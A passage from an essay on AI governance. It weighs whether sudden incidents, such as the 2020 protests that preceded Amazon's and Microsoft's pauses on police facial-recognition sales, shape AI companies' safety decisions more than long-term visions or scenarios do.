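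Outside events may also have changed companies' behaviour on facial recognition more than PAI did. PAI produced educational material on the technology but took no position on whether anyone should use it. In June 2020, during the largest protests in American history, Amazon and Microsoft announced that they would temporarily stop selling facial recognition to the police. VentureBeat reports the timing but not the companies' reasons, though the timing makes it very likely that the protests played a part.

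These examples suggest that incidents can change a company's priorities faster than visions do. They do not show that incidents matter more overall, because people notice and remember decisions that follow a dramatic event. A vision might make an official slightly more willing to support a new tax ten years later, and she might not remember where she first came across the idea. A fairer study would start with the decisions: researchers could randomly choose 40 changes in AI companies' safety practices and ask the people responsible what prompted each one and what alternatives they considered.

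A sudden incident can also be a poor guide to what should happen next. A break-in gives a company a reason to stop training, but it does not settle who should share the wealth if the company later builds a safe system. Responses to incidents may also be brief. OpenAI's pause lasted two weeks, and the halt in police sales was announced as temporary. DeepMind, by contrast, built its new rules into a review that every relevant project has to pass.

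Some harms may never produce an incident. If underemployment spreads gradually, as in PAI's Slow scenario, no single event would force a minister to respond, so she would have to act on the basis of a scenario or a statistic.
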